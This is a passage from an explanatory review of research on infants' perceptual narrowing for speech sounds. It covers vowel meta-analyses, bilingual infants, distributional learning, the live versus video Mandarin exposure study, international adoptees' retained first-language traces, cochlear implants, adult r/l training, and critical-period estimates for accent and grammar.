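A single experiment with a dozen infants can't settle such dates, so a meta-analysis, which pools many experiments, is more useful. *Perceptual Attunement in Vowels* (Tsuji and Cristia, 2014) collected studies that had tested at least two age groups on the same vowel contrast, and obtained 97 usable results from 1,613 infants. It expressed each result as an effect size, which is how strongly infants responded to a change of vowel divided by how much their responses varied. The average effect size was 0.40.

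The effect size for native vowels rose by a statistically significant 0.001 or so per day of age, or about 0.18 over six months. For non-native vowels it fell at a similar rate, but this decline was not significant on its own (p = 0.146). The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.021), and responses to native and non-native vowels differed reliably only in infants older than about six months. The pooled evidence therefore shows that perception of native and non-native vowels diverges with age, but it does not establish that infants lose the ability to distinguish non-native vowels.

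Tsuji and Cristia think the missing decline may reflect a shortage of data, since only 22 of the 97 results were for non-native vowels. The data sets they have put online are also uneven, with 2,491 infants in *Vowel discrimination (native)* and only 573 in *Vowel discrimination (non-native)*. They also found signs of publication bias. Small studies with small effects were scarcer than expected, probably because some researchers never published them, so the true effects may be smaller than the reported average.

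### Contrasts that do not follow the pattern

Zulu has click consonants, which speakers make by sucking the tongue away from the roof of the mouth or the side teeth. English has nothing like them, yet English-learning infants distinguish Zulu clicks throughout the first year and beyond, and English-speaking adults also distinguish them well. Lack of exposure therefore cannot be the only reason infants lose the ability to distinguish some foreign speech sounds.

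The usual explanation is that English speakers don't hear clicks as speech, so their speech habits don't apply. Catherine Best, the psychologist who ran the click experiments, built on this idea in her perceptual assimilation model, in which the ease of telling foreign sounds apart depends on how they relate to the listener's own consonants and vowels. If two foreign sounds resemble one native sound, as the two Hindi t's resemble the English t, they become hard to tell apart. If they resemble two different native sounds, or none, they stay easy to tell apart. For example, German has a vowel contrast close to the one in *sheep* and *ship*, and English speakers hear it easily because each German vowel resembles a different English one.

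Other contrasts are hard from the start. *Effects of the distribution of acoustic cues* (2011) cites an experiment in which infants of six to eight months could not distinguish n from the ng of *sing* at the start of a syllable. This was true of infants learning English, which never puts ng there, and of infants learning Filipino, which does, so Filipino infants have to learn the contrast from experience. English-learning infants have a similar problem with the first consonants of *den* and *then*. A year of English was clearly not enough to learn this contrast fully, since Polka and colleagues found that English learners improved between the end of the first year and the age of four, and again by adulthood, while French speakers did not change at any age.

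Experience with a native contrast doesn't always preserve infants' ability to hear it, either. English-learning infants get worse at distinguishing s from z during the first year, even though English has pairs of words such as *sip* and *zip* that differ only in those sounds. In another experiment, English-learning infants stopped distinguishing two variants of a single English consonant, although they heard both every day. Hearing two sounds is therefore not enough for infants to keep distinguishing them. It may also matter whether the difference between the sounds can change a word's meaning.

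If learning the native language causes the decline, the decline should come sooner for sounds that resemble common native sounds. The 2011 paper reports an argument that English-learning infants lose the Hindi t contrast before the Salish k contrast because English uses t-like consonants more than k-like ones. That order would fit the entrenchment account, but Werker and Tees found the opposite in six infants. At eight to ten months, all six still passed on the Hindi contrast, while three had already failed on the Salish one. Six infants are too few to refute the idea, but their results show that the reported order is weak evidence for it.

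### Infants with two languages

Bilingual infants divide their listening between two languages, so they hear less of each. Catalan distinguishes two e-like vowels that Spanish does not, and adults who speak only Spanish have trouble telling them apart. In a 2003 study that Polka and colleagues describe, Laura Bosch and Núria Sebastián-Gallés tested infants growing up with only Catalan, only Spanish or both. At four months all three groups distinguished the vowels. At eight months only the Catalan infants did. By 12 months the bilingual infants could distinguish the vowels again, and did so as well as the Catalan infants.

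Two later studies found the same dip and recovery for consonants. Polka and colleagues suggest that the bilingual infants may have heard too few examples of the contrast by eight months, or may have had trouble with a contrast that matters in only one of their languages. They also suggest that the infants may have understood the task differently, in which case the dip would be weak evidence of what they could hear.

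If the bilingual infants heard each language about half the time, their recovery suggests that an infant needs less than a full year of one language for this contrast. It also shows that narrowing does not follow a fixed schedule for losing every contrast that one main language lacks, since these infants kept a contrast missing from half of their input.

### Learning from peaks

Infants of this age don't know enough words to work out that *rock* and *lock* mean different things. They must learn which differences matter from some other feature of the speech they hear, possibly how often each sound occurs.

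If a language has two consonants along some acoustic scale, most examples of them will fall near one of two typical values, so a graph of how often each value occurs will have two peaks. If the language has only one consonant there, the graph will have one peak. An infant who kept track of these frequencies could learn whether the language has one consonant or two without knowing any words, a process called distributional learning.

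Maye, Werker and Gerken (2002), in *Infant sensitivity to distributional information can affect phonetic discrimination*, tested whether how often infants hear particular speech sounds affects which ones they can tell apart. Infants of six and eight months listened for about two minutes to a series of syllables that changed in small steps from one consonant to another. Every infant heard the whole series, but one group heard syllables from the middle most often (one peak), and the other heard syllables from near the two ends most often (two peaks). In a series of eight steps, for instance, the one-peak group would mostly hear steps 4 and 5, and the two-peak group steps 2 and 7. Afterwards, the two-peak group distinguished the syllables at the ends of the series, and the one-peak group did not.

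Because the infants could already tell these syllables apart before the experiment, it showed that one peak can remove a distinction, but not that two peaks can create one. *Statistical cues facilitate infants' discrimination of difficult phonetic contrasts*, a follow-up, points this out and tests whether two peaks can help infants with contrasts they find hard. Later evidence for vowels is mixed. Two experiments from 2006 did not change infants' vowel perception in this way, but the mismatch study of two- to three-month-olds mentioned earlier found an effect after 12 minutes of listening. Cristia (2018), in *Statistical sound category learning*, lists 20 experiments of this type with 634 infants in all, or about 32 per experiment, which is not many for an effect that varies so much.

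### Magnets and commitment

In Kuhl's native language magnet theory, the peaks, which are the most frequent versions of a sound, become prototypes. Each prototype pulls similar sounds towards it, so the listener hears them as more alike than they are, while differences near the boundary between two prototypes become easier to hear. The theory explains the results from the American and Swedish infants, because each group had become less sensitive to differences among sounds close to the vowel it heard most.

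Adults may help by exaggerating their vowels when they talk to babies. They tend to stretch the vowels and make them further apart than in ordinary talk, which would make the peaks more distinct. The meta-analysis *Acoustic Exaggeration of Vowels in Infant Directed Speech* confirms that mothers do this in at least ten languages. Kuhl and colleagues also report that infants did better on consonant tests when their mothers exaggerated more, though this is a correlation, and mothers who exaggerate may differ in other ways.

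Kuhl and colleagues explain why the effects last through neural commitment, the version of the entrenchment account mentioned earlier. As an infant hears a language, brain circuits specialise in its patterns. These circuits make native words easier to pick out, but they interfere with hearing sounds that a foreign language groups differently. Japanese adults, for example, attend to an acoustic cue that is irrelevant to English r and l. On this view, infants can learn two languages at once because the commitment is still weak.

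Part of the decline may come from infants learning to ignore differences between foreign sounds. Kuhl and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which the eight- to ten-month-olds who did best on two non-speech tasks, sorting pictures and finding a hidden object, did worst on a Hindi contrast. There was no such link for native contrasts. Infants who control their attention better might hear the foreign difference but disregard it.

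### Categories or a perceptual space

These theories usually assume that by their first birthday infants have learned phonetic categories, which correspond roughly to the consonants and vowels of their language. *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues, 2021) argues that the evidence for this is weak. It suggests that infants learn a perceptual space, in which the distance between two sounds reflects how different they seem to the infant. In this account, experience with a language stretches the space in some directions and shrinks it in others, and the child divides it into consonants and vowels only later.

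Their simplest illustration is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Suppose a learner describes every 10 milliseconds of speech by a list of numbers, such as the energy at each pitch. The method finds the combinations of numbers that vary most across all the speech heard and discards those that vary least. If two sounds, such as r and l, differ only in the discarded combinations, they end up with the same description and the learner can no longer tell them apart, even though it has never formed a unit for either one.

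Feldman and colleagues' main argument against early categories is that everyday speech doesn't have clear peaks. Its categories overlap heavily because speakers, speeds and neighbouring sounds vary so much. Computer models that learn categories from peaks have done well on simplified data, such as a single speaker or a few vowels, and much worse on realistic recordings. The two-minute experiments show that infants are sensitive to peaks when a researcher supplies them, but not whether infants can find peaks in the speech they hear at home.

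In Kuhl's experiments, infants who had learned to turn their heads when a vowel changed kept doing so with new speakers. Defenders of early categories can cite this as evidence that infants already know to attend to the vowel rather than the voice. But Kuhl noticed that the infants at first also turned for changes of voice, and did so less as the session went on. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the infants learned to ignore the voice during the experiment, because turning was rewarded with a toy only when the vowel changed.

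The two accounts differ most clearly over what happens along a series of small steps from one sound to another, such as r to l. If infants are forming categories, then between six and twelve months their ability to hear a step across the boundary between r and l should improve relative to their ability to hear equal steps on either side, producing a growing peak in discrimination. If they are only reshaping a perceptual space, they could become more sensitive along the whole series, with no new peak.

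Little of the existing evidence is of this kind. A meta-analysis of English-learning infants' perception of consonants such as b and p found no sign that the discrimination peak sharpens in the first year, but one study of French-learning infants found a change in the direction expected if infants were forming categories. A peak alone is weak evidence, because chinchillas and monkeys also have one for some consonant pairs. Between the ages of three and seven, children sort sounds into categories increasingly sharply, though some still do so less sharply than adults.

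Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that no direct evidence yet shows that infants learn a perceptual space either. Their most concrete support comes from a computer model that learned from raw speech and reproduced the difference between American and Japanese infants on r and l, although its units were nothing like consonants and vowels. More models of both kinds, trained on natural recordings and compared with infants on contrasts the modellers had not used before, could help settle the question.

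If infants have the sound categories of their language by 12 months, they have learned a great deal from very little input, about a thousand hours of speech. If they have only a perceptual space shaped by the language, learning the categories takes years more listening and draws on the many words that an older child knows.

### Five hours of Mandarin

In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) exposed American nine-month-olds to natural speech in Mandarin. The infants attended 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, five hours in all. In each session, one of four native speakers sat on the floor with up to three infants, read to them from picture books for ten minutes and played with them for fifteen. A control group had the same sessions in English.

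The infants then took a head-turn test on two Mandarin consonants, roughly a "ch" and a "sh", that differ in how quickly they reach their loudest point. Infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7 percent on average and the control group 56.7 percent, where chance was 50 percent. The infants took the test 2 to 12 days after their last session, and those who waited longer did no worse. The Mandarin group's scores did not differ reliably from those of infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

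Five hours of speech, about half of one percent of what an infant hears in a year, was enough to make a difference for this contrast at this age. Kuhl and colleagues found that each infant heard about 33,000 syllables on average, including roughly a thousand examples of each of the two test syllables.

Kuhl and colleagues chose nine-month-olds because the decline is under way but incomplete at that age, so the five hours of sessions may have revived an ability that the infants still partly had. That would take less input than building one from nothing. The infants also had nine months of experience with English, which may have taught them a good deal about listening to speech in general. The test covered one contrast, with ten infants in the Mandarin group, so finding no reliable difference from infants in Taiwan doesn't show that the two groups were equal.

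In a second experiment, Kuhl and colleagues gave other nine-month-olds the same amount of exposure through films of the same four speakers with the same books and toys. One group watched the films, while another only heard the sound.

| Group | Infants who finished | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Result on the Mandarin contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 of 16 | about 33,000 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
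| Live English (control) | 11 of 16 | none | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on video | 15 of 16 | about 50,000 | 2.8 | no better than control |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 of 16 | about 50,000 | 1.5 | no better than control |

The infants exposed to recordings heard 50% more syllables than those exposed to a live speaker but showed no learning on the test, so the amount of speech can't explain the difference. Kuhl and colleagues think that a live person holds an infant's attention and provides cues by looking at the object they are naming.

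Differences in attention could also explain the result, because the infants paid less attention to recordings. The video group was far more attentive than the sound-only group but learned no more, which is evidence against attention as the full explanation. However, an observer scored attention by where the infants were looking, which is a poor measure of how closely the sound-only group was listening. More infants also dropped out of the live sessions. If the fussier ones left, the ten who finished the live Mandarin sessions may have been unusually good learners, although the live English group lost nearly as many infants and still did poorly.

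The infants in Maye and colleagues' study did learn from a loudspeaker, in about two minutes. Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to those infants hearing a few syllables repeatedly, while the Mandarin recordings mixed the test syllables with tens of thousands of others. In speech that varied, an infant may need a person to indicate what to listen to. If so, hours of speech are a poor measure of how much usable data an infant gets, because an infant would learn more from an hour with a parent than from an hour of television. A speech model trained on recordings gets only sound, like the infants in the sound-only group.

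Even in normal surroundings, more exposure may not mean better discrimination. Tsuji, Fikkert and colleagues (2017), in *The more, the better?*, noted that researchers had long assumed it does but had not checked this directly. They tested Dutch infants aged five to eight months on a common Dutch vowel contrast and a rare one, and the infants distinguished both about equally well. Once an infant has heard a modest number of examples, more may do little to improve discrimination.

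### Early discrimination and later vocabulary

Infants who are good at telling apart the sounds of their native language at six or seven months tend to talk sooner. In a 2004 study that Kuhl and colleagues describe, six-month-olds who were better at distinguishing the vowels of *tea* and *two* had more advanced language at 13, 16 and 24 months. This could just mean that bright infants, or infants with good hearing, do well at both distinguishing sounds and learning language.

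Kuhl and colleagues tried to exclude that explanation by also testing a foreign contrast. They measured the mismatch responses of 30 infants at seven and a half months to the English p and t and to a contrast from Mandarin or Spanish, and later had the parents mark on a checklist the words their child said. Infants with stronger responses to the English contrast said more words at 24 months (correlation magnitude 0.61), while those with stronger responses to the foreign contrast said fewer (0.39). Sharp hearing or general intelligence should help with both contrasts, so neither easily explains the opposite correlations. Kuhl and colleagues conclude that infants whose brains specialize in English sooner also learn English words sooner.

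The samples were small, with usable recordings from only 24 infants for the English contrast and 22 for a foreign one. The reported p values for these correlations match one-sided tests, which count only a result in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, the link between the foreign contrast and vocabulary would not be significant (p ≈ 0.08), although a separate analysis of how fast each child's vocabulary grew does support it.

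The pattern also doesn't show that early tuning to speech sounds causes faster word learning. Infants whose parents talk to them much more than others do would hear more native speech, tune in to its sounds earlier and learn words faster, even if neither kind of learning helped the other. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to change how well infants hear a native contrast, as the Mandarin sessions did for a foreign one, and then count the infants' words a year later.

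## Whether the window closes for good

If the critical period for speech sounds closes for good, adults should still show the effects of a language they heard only as babies, and they should be unable to learn the sound contrasts of a language they did not hear then. Researchers cannot give babies a language and then take it away, but some people's lives come close to that experiment. Children adopted abroad stop hearing their first language, some deaf children get no usable language until years after birth, and adult migrants learn a second language after their first is firmly established.

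### Adoptees who stopped hearing their first language

Children adopted abroad who could already speak their first language begin to lose words from it within months, and as adults they report no memory of it, according to *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017).

Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, looked for traces of Korean in eight adults whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees did no better than French people with no exposure to Korean at picking out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages, or at recognising common Korean words. In a brain scanner, they responded to Korean much as they did to languages they had never heard. A 2004 follow-up tested adoptees on Korean consonants and again found no advantage. The adoptees seemed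 to have lost their first language, which is hard to reconcile with a critical period whose effects are irreversible.

Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, came to the opposite conclusion. They scanned 48 girls aged 9 to 17 in Montreal, according to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*. Some had only ever spoken French, some spoke both Chinese and French, and some had been adopted from China as infants and now spoke only French. On average, the adoptees had left China at 12.8 months and had not heard Chinese for 12.6 years. When they told Chinese tones apart, they used an area of the left temporal lobe, just as the bilingual girls did. The girls who had never heard Chinese used the corresponding area on the right, which suggests that they treated the tones as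 pitch, while the adoptees treated them as language.

This kind of brain scan shows how a listener processes a sound, but not whether the old knowledge is useful to them. In *Early phonology revealed by international adoptees' birth language retention*, Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017) tested this by teaching Korean consonants to 29 Dutch adults who had left Korea as children and to 29 other Dutch adults of similar age and education. Korean has three t-like consonants where Dutch has one voiceless t. The three consonants distinguish the Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask", and they differ in how soon the voice starts after the consonant and in the pitch of the following vowel.

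In each trial, the participants heard a made-up word, chose which of the three consonants it began with, and learned whether they were right. They did 13 sessions of 75 trials in less than two weeks. They also took tests on the three p-like and three k-like consonants, which differ in the same way but were not in the training. Choi and colleagues' supplement gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 33 percent.

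| Consonants | Group | Before training | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-like (trained) | Adoptees | 38.5% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| t-like (trained) | Other Dutch adults | 38.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| p-like (untrained) | Adoptees | 39.9% | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| p-like (untrained) | Other Dutch adults | 39.6% | 41.2% | 46.2% |
| k-like (untrained) | Adoptees | 39.1% | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| k-like (untrained) | Other Dutch adults | 37.2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |

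The adoptees started level with the other group but were about seven points ahead on the trained consonants at the midway test. By the end, the other group had narrowed the gap to under four points. Neither group came close to the native Koreans, who averaged 96 percent. The adoptees had kept an ability to learn the consonants faster at first.

### How the adoptee results fit together

Before training, Choi and colleagues' adoptees were no better at Korean than other Dutch adults, which matches what Pallier and colleagues found in adoptees who received no training. On a vocabulary test of ten words that Korean babies know, such as those for "peekaboo" and "bath", the Dutch adoptees scored 46 percent and the comparison group 48 percent. *Enhanced processing of a lost language* (Choi, Broersma and Cutler, 2015) reports that the same adoptees also had no advantage when they only had to judge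 whether two Korean consonants were the same or different. A researcher who gave only these tests would have concluded that the adoptees had retained nothing from their early exposure to Korean.

Other studies also find the advantage early in relearning. *Early childhood language memory in the speech perception of international adoptees* tested students in the second week of a beginners' Korean course. The 12 adoptees, who had come from Korea as young children, all but one before their first birthday, identified Korean consonants better than 13 classmates with no earlier exposure. Choi and colleagues describe a study of students who had studied Korean for about two years, which found no difference between adoptees and their classmates, presumably because the classmates had caught up by then.

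Pierce and colleagues' result fits too, because a person's brain can process a sound in an unusual way without the person hearing it any better. With only eight adoptees, Pallier and colleagues could also easily have missed a modest effect. Their adoptees had heard far more Korean than a baby adopted at four months, so a lack of early exposure can't explain the null result.

One later study is harder to reconcile with the idea that the knowledge surfaces only in relearning. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, measured mismatch responses in 19 young adults who had moved from China to Sweden at 5 to 48 months of age. The adoptees watched a silent comedy while syllables played, with no practice beforehand. Their brains responded more strongly to a change of Chinese tone than to a change between two Swedish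 vowels (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). Chinese speakers showed the same difference, but larger, and Swedish speakers showed almost none. Tones may leave a stronger trace than consonants, or a mismatch response may detect knowledge that a person cannot use in a listening test. Some of the adoptees had also visited China briefly or been taught a little Chinese at school.

Later exposure is a bigger problem in *Evidence for preserved phonetic sensitivity to lexical tones in Chinese international adoptees*, by Chang, Perrachione and Lim. Their nine American adoptees told Mandarin tones apart better than English speakers did and worse than Mandarin speakers did, but six of the nine had later studied Mandarin or otherwise been exposed to it, one of them for 11 years. Chang and colleagues doubt that this exposure explains the result. Their doubt seems too strong, because the adoptees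 who knew more Mandarin were better at telling spoken tones apart (correlation 0.78).

### How little exposure leaves a trace

The Dutch study also bears on how much input a learner needs. Fourteen of its adoptees had left Korea at three to five months and the other fifteen at 17 months or later, but the advantage was about equally large in both groups. If children hear a thousand hours of speech a year, a baby who leaves at four months has heard about 300 hours of Korean, while a child who leaves at 39 months, the later group's average, has heard about ten times as much.

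This equality may be misleading. The early group was six years younger on average and had 13 women and one man, while the later group had eight women and seven men. Choi and colleagues found that younger participants and women generally learned the consonants better. These differences favoured the early group, so they could be hiding a benefit of longer exposure. There is stronger evidence that a few months were enough for *some* benefit, since the early group also outperformed a comparison group of similar age and sex.

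Infants of three to five months can still hear most foreign contrasts, and their perception of consonants usually narrows only after eight months. The lasting effect of Korean had therefore begun before the narrowing that researchers use to date the critical period. Perceptual narrowing may be a late sign of learning that started much earlier.

It is less clear what the babies had learned. Because the advantage extended to p-like and k-like consonants, *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months* (2025) treats it as evidence that young infants already pick up abstract features shared by several consonants. The perceptual-space account of Feldman and colleagues could also explain it. If hearing Korean stretches the listener's sense of voice timing and pitch, all three sets of consonants should become easier to learn, even without categories. Choi and colleagues also found that the adoptees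 improved more than the others at pronouncing the consonants, although nobody had taught them to. Adoptees who had left Korea before they could talk did as well as those who had left later.

The advantage does not seem to extend to grammar. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost but not erased* that Korean adoptees in Sweden did better than other Swedish speakers only on Korean sounds, and did worse at judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical.

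New scans suggest that the early language also affects the brain's wiring. Petrova (2026), in *The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain*, reports on a study in which Elise Barbeau, Denise Klein and colleagues scanned 36 adoptees who had left China between three months and two years of age. The nerve-fibre bundles that serve language were about as large on the right side of the brain as on the left, as in Mandarin-French bilinguals. In people who had never been exposed to a tone language, the bundles were larger on the left. These groups also differed in ancestry, which could explain the difference. The usual reply is that white adults who learn a tone language show the same change, but if adults can acquire this wiring, it is not evidence that only infants can.

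### Children who start to hear late

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and sends them straight to the auditory nerve. A child born deaf who receives one at age four has learned no earlier speech sounds that could interfere with new ones. If interference from a first language were the only obstacle to late learning, such a child should learn speech sounds about as easily as a baby.

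In 2002, Anu Sharma, Michael Dorman and Anthony Spahr tested 104 children with cochlear implants. They measured the delay between a syllable and the first large wave of activity it sets off in the auditory cortex. In hearing children, this delay shortens with age. Most children who had received their implants by about three and a half had normal delays, often within months of starting to hear. Most of those who received them after seven did not, and results were mixed for those in between. This looks like a sensitive period that ends gradually, several years after perceptual narrowing does. The measure is crude, however, because it only shows how promptly the cortex reacts to sound. A child could have a normal delay and still confuse *p* with *b*.

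Spoken language follows a similar gradient. In 2010 John Niparko and colleagues reported on 188 American children who received cochlear implants before the age of five. In the three years after surgery, those who received them earliest, especially before 18 months, progressed fastest in understanding and speaking. Parents and doctors decided when each child had surgery, so the groups differed in other ways. Children also progressed faster if they had more hearing left before the operation, more responsive parents or richer families.

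Adults who went deaf after learning to talk usually understand speech again with a cochlear implant. People who were born deaf and receive an implant as adults usually notice and enjoy sound but understand much less speech without lip-reading. Entrenchment alone can't easily explain this difference, because people born deaf have no earlier speech sounds to unlearn. But the difference doesn't show that age alone closed the window, because years of silence also change the auditory system, and other senses may take over parts of it. An implant also delivers a much coarser signal than a healthy ear, and someone who remembers how speech sounds can fill in more of what is missing.

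### Late first languages in sign

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and some of these children get very little language of any kind until they reach a school where others sign. Because they can see signs clearly, their case shows how a late start affects language when the learner can perceive it well. In Rachel Mayberry's comparison, people who had started this way did worse than late signers who already knew English.

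Starting late harms some parts of language more than others. In 1990 Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had signed from birth, from the age of four to six, or from after the age of 12. All had signed daily for at least 30 years, yet the later they had begun, the worse they did on the small changes of form that add meaning to a sign, much as endings do to English verbs. The late starters handled basic word order as well as the others.

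Signs also have something like phonemes, such as the shape of the hand and the place where it moves. Mayberry and Susan Fischer found in 1989 that when people who had signed from birth misremembered a sentence, they tended to replace a sign with one related in meaning, while late learners tended to replace it with one that looked similar. Late learners seem to spend so much effort on recognising the form of a sign that they have less left for its meaning. Difficulty recognising signs could therefore hold back grammar as well, so a low grammar score doesn't prove that grammar has its own window.

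*Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity* (Cheng, Roth and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 12 deaf people who had signed from birth, 12 hearing people who had learned to sign as a second language, and three deaf people who had had almost no language in childhood. The first two groups had similar language pathways, so neither deafness nor signing changes them much. All three people deprived of early language had altered pathways, mainly in the left hemisphere. Three cases can't show which years matter, but they fit the view that having no first language in childhood does more harm than learning a second language late.

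### Teaching adults to hear r and l

Soon after narrowing, a small amount of relevant experience can reverse it. Infants normally get worse at telling monkeys' voices apart between 6 and 12 months. In *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, Friendly, Rendall and Trainor (2013) gave the parents of 24 infants a picture book about a monkey family with a recording of real monkey calls. After two short sessions a day for two weeks, about three hours in all, the 12-month-olds told new monkeys apart much better than untrained infants of the same age and slightly better than untrained six-month-olds. The effect was large, although the study tested monkey voices rather than phonemes and the untrained infants came from an earlier experiment.

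Adults need more help. Many Japanese people who have studied English for years still confuse r and l, and early training with artificial syllables in a single voice did not carry over well to real speech. In the 1990s David Pisoni and his colleagues got better results with many real words and many voices. The trainee hears a word, picks *rock* or *lock* on a screen, and learns at once whether the answer was right. The variety stops the trainee from relying on one speaker's quirks.

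In an experiment that Ann Bradlow, Pisoni and colleagues published in 1997, 11 Japanese adults did 45 short sessions of training in telling English r from l over three to four weeks. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 81 percent, where guessing would score 50. English speakers also found the trainees' pronunciation of r and l clearer, although the training had involved only listening. The trainees had kept the improvement three months later. In a 1994 experiment with three weeks of training, accuracy fell by only two points in the three months after training, and after six months it was still 4.5 points above its level before training.

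So adults can learn the contrast and retain some of what they learn. They still perform well below native listeners, who make almost no mistakes on such words. Their training also gives them feedback on hundreds of answers, which no infant gets.

Ordinary exposure to English does little to help Japanese adults tell r from l. The entrenchment explanation is that hearing the two as one consonant reinforces the habit of doing so. Bruce McCandliss, James McClelland and colleagues (2002) tested this in another experiment, reasoning that exaggerated versions, which listeners do hear as different, should not reinforce the habit. One group of Japanese adults started with exaggerated sounds and moved to harder ones as they improved, while another heard a difficult pair throughout. Without feedback, the first group improved markedly in three 20-minute sessions, and the second improved little if at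 all. With feedback, both groups improved.

The result supports the idea that exposure fails partly because of entrenchment. It also shows that an hour of listening can overcome this obstacle, which would be surprising if the relevant brain circuits had lost their plasticity.

After training, though, Japanese listeners may still use a Japanese consonant category to tell English r from l. Paul Iverson, Valerie Hazan and Briony Bannister compared four kinds of r and l training in 2005 and found them about equally effective, but the listeners came to label a sound as l when it resembled the Japanese consonant. Learning to hear a contrast also may not make it easier to learn words that depend on it. *Constraints on novel word learning in heritage speakers* describes an experiment in which English speakers got better at hearing Portuguese contrasts but still had trouble learning made-up words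 that differed only in those sounds.

Training changes adult brains as well. In *fMRI Evidence for Cortical Modification during Learning of Mandarin Lexical Tone*, Wang, Sereno and colleagues scanned six English speakers before and after they practised Mandarin tones. As they improved, activity spread over a larger part of the left temporal lobe, in the same general area that the adoptees in Pierce and colleagues' study used.

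Researchers have also tried to make adult brains more receptive during practice. In 2020 Fernando Llanos and colleagues stimulated a nerve through the skin of the outer ear, too weakly to feel, as English speakers learned Mandarin tones. The stimulation improved learning of the easier tones but not the harder ones. It did not give adults back an infant's ability to learn speech sounds, and the experiment, like the valproate one on absolute pitch, needs repeating. For now, practice is the method with the best evidence. *From meaning to sound* (2025) cites many studies in which listening practice improves both perception and pronunciation.

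### Age of arrival and accent

If a window closed at a fixed age, people who moved to a new country just before that age should sound native, and those who moved just after it should not. James Flege, Murray Munro and Ian MacKay tested this in 1995. They recorded 240 Italian speakers who had arrived in Canada between the ages of 2 and 23 and had lived there for decades, and asked native English speakers to rate their accents. Accents grew steadily stronger with age of arrival, with no sudden change at puberty or any other age. Some people who had arrived as young children had a detectable accent.

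A steady slope counts against a sharp offset, but it could reflect either a slow loss of plasticity or growing interference from Italian. A child who arrives at 12 is older than one who arrives at 6 and also has six more years of Italian. Accent also measures speaking, and a person may hear a contrast that they can't produce. White and colleagues note in their review that age of arrival affects perception as well.

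Even a first-language accent can change in adulthood. *More foreign-accented but more comprehensible* describes Germans who had emigrated at an average age of 27 and lived abroad for 37 years. Listeners in Germany noticed a foreign accent in their German and took some of them for non-native speakers. The same paper cites a study of Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose recent German has a foreign accent that it lacked early in his career. These changes happened over decades, however, and the speakers did not lose their German.

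### Grammar and the age of 17

The best-known recent estimate of when a window closes concerns grammar. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker (2018) put an English grammar quiz online and collected results from about 670,000 native speakers and learners. With so many people, they could try to separate the effects of current age, the age at which a person started English, and years of experience, which are usually correlated.

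The model assigned everyone a learning rate that was constant in childhood and could decline from some age onwards. In the best fit, the rate fell sharply at 17.4 years. People who began learning after about age 10 to 12 rarely reached native level. On this model, they could still learn well when they began, but grammar takes many years to master and their learning rate dropped before they had finished.

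Tony Chen and Hartshorne found a similar pattern in 2021 with more than 1.1 million people. Frans van der Slik and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the original data, fitting different kinds of learner separately, and found that the sharp drop did not hold for all of them. A steady decline fitted later learners better. A drop at 17 or 18 could also have a social cause, since many people leave school then and have less time to study. Nobody followed the same people over time, so the researchers inferred the learning rate by comparing people of different ages.

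Whichever analysis is right, these ages are for grammar and aren't direct evidence about speech sounds. A 16-year-old whose ability to learn grammar is intact may have had trouble with foreign consonants since about age one. But the grammar result does weaken the idea that a single window for language closes in infancy.

### Closure, decline or interference

The window for learning speech sounds does not close completely. Japanese adults can learn to tell r from l, and Dutch adults with no Korean background improved from 38 to 50 percent correct on three Korean consonants in under two weeks. A few weeks of practice are a poor test of whether adults can become fully native, since infants get months of full-time exposure and children get years.

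Interference from the first language explains much of what remains. Age alone can't explain why r and l are hard for Japanese adults but easy for German ones, or why English speakers struggle with the Hindi t sounds but not with Zulu clicks. The listener's first language predicts which contrasts will be hard. Pallier (2017) suggests that actively using a first language keeps people from learning a second one perfectly, and that the brain's language circuits need not have lost their plasticity.

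Evidence from adoptees partly supports this. They keep traces of the old language and still learn the new one well, so an early language does not seem to do much harm once it falls out of use. Norrman and colleagues tested whether the two languages compete and found no sign of it, since adoptees with stronger responses to Chinese tones also tended to have stronger responses to Swedish vowels. But the same was true of people who had never been adopted, so the link may only reflect whose brain signals are easier to record. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (Pierce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) does report a drawback of a kind. Adoptees from China did as well as other French speakers on a memory task with French sounds, but they also used brain areas that control attention.

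Interference can't be the whole explanation, because people born deaf who first hear speech as adults do badly even though they have no earlier speech sounds to interfere. Either age or a long absence of input must also reduce plasticity. The evidence therefore best fits a sensitive period, in which listeners gradually become less able to pick up new contrasts just by hearing them. In adults who already speak a language, interference probably causes much of this decline. How much is uncertain, because experience with a first language increases with age, and no study of hearing migrants can fully separate the two.

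## How much language infants hear and models are given

English-learning infants have mostly stopped distinguishing the two Hindi t's by 10 to 12 months, so they must already have heard enough English for this to happen. The amount is uncertain. A thousand hours of speech a year is a reasonable estimate for an American infant, but the total varies greatly between families and cultures and depends on what researchers count as input.

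### Recording a child's day

In the 1980s, Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded American families at home for an hour at a time and extrapolated from the recordings to estimate how many words children hear. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), a study of language models, takes a range of 10 to 33 million words by the age of three from their work. However, a family may talk more than usual with a researcher in the room, and an hour of play isn't typical of a whole day.

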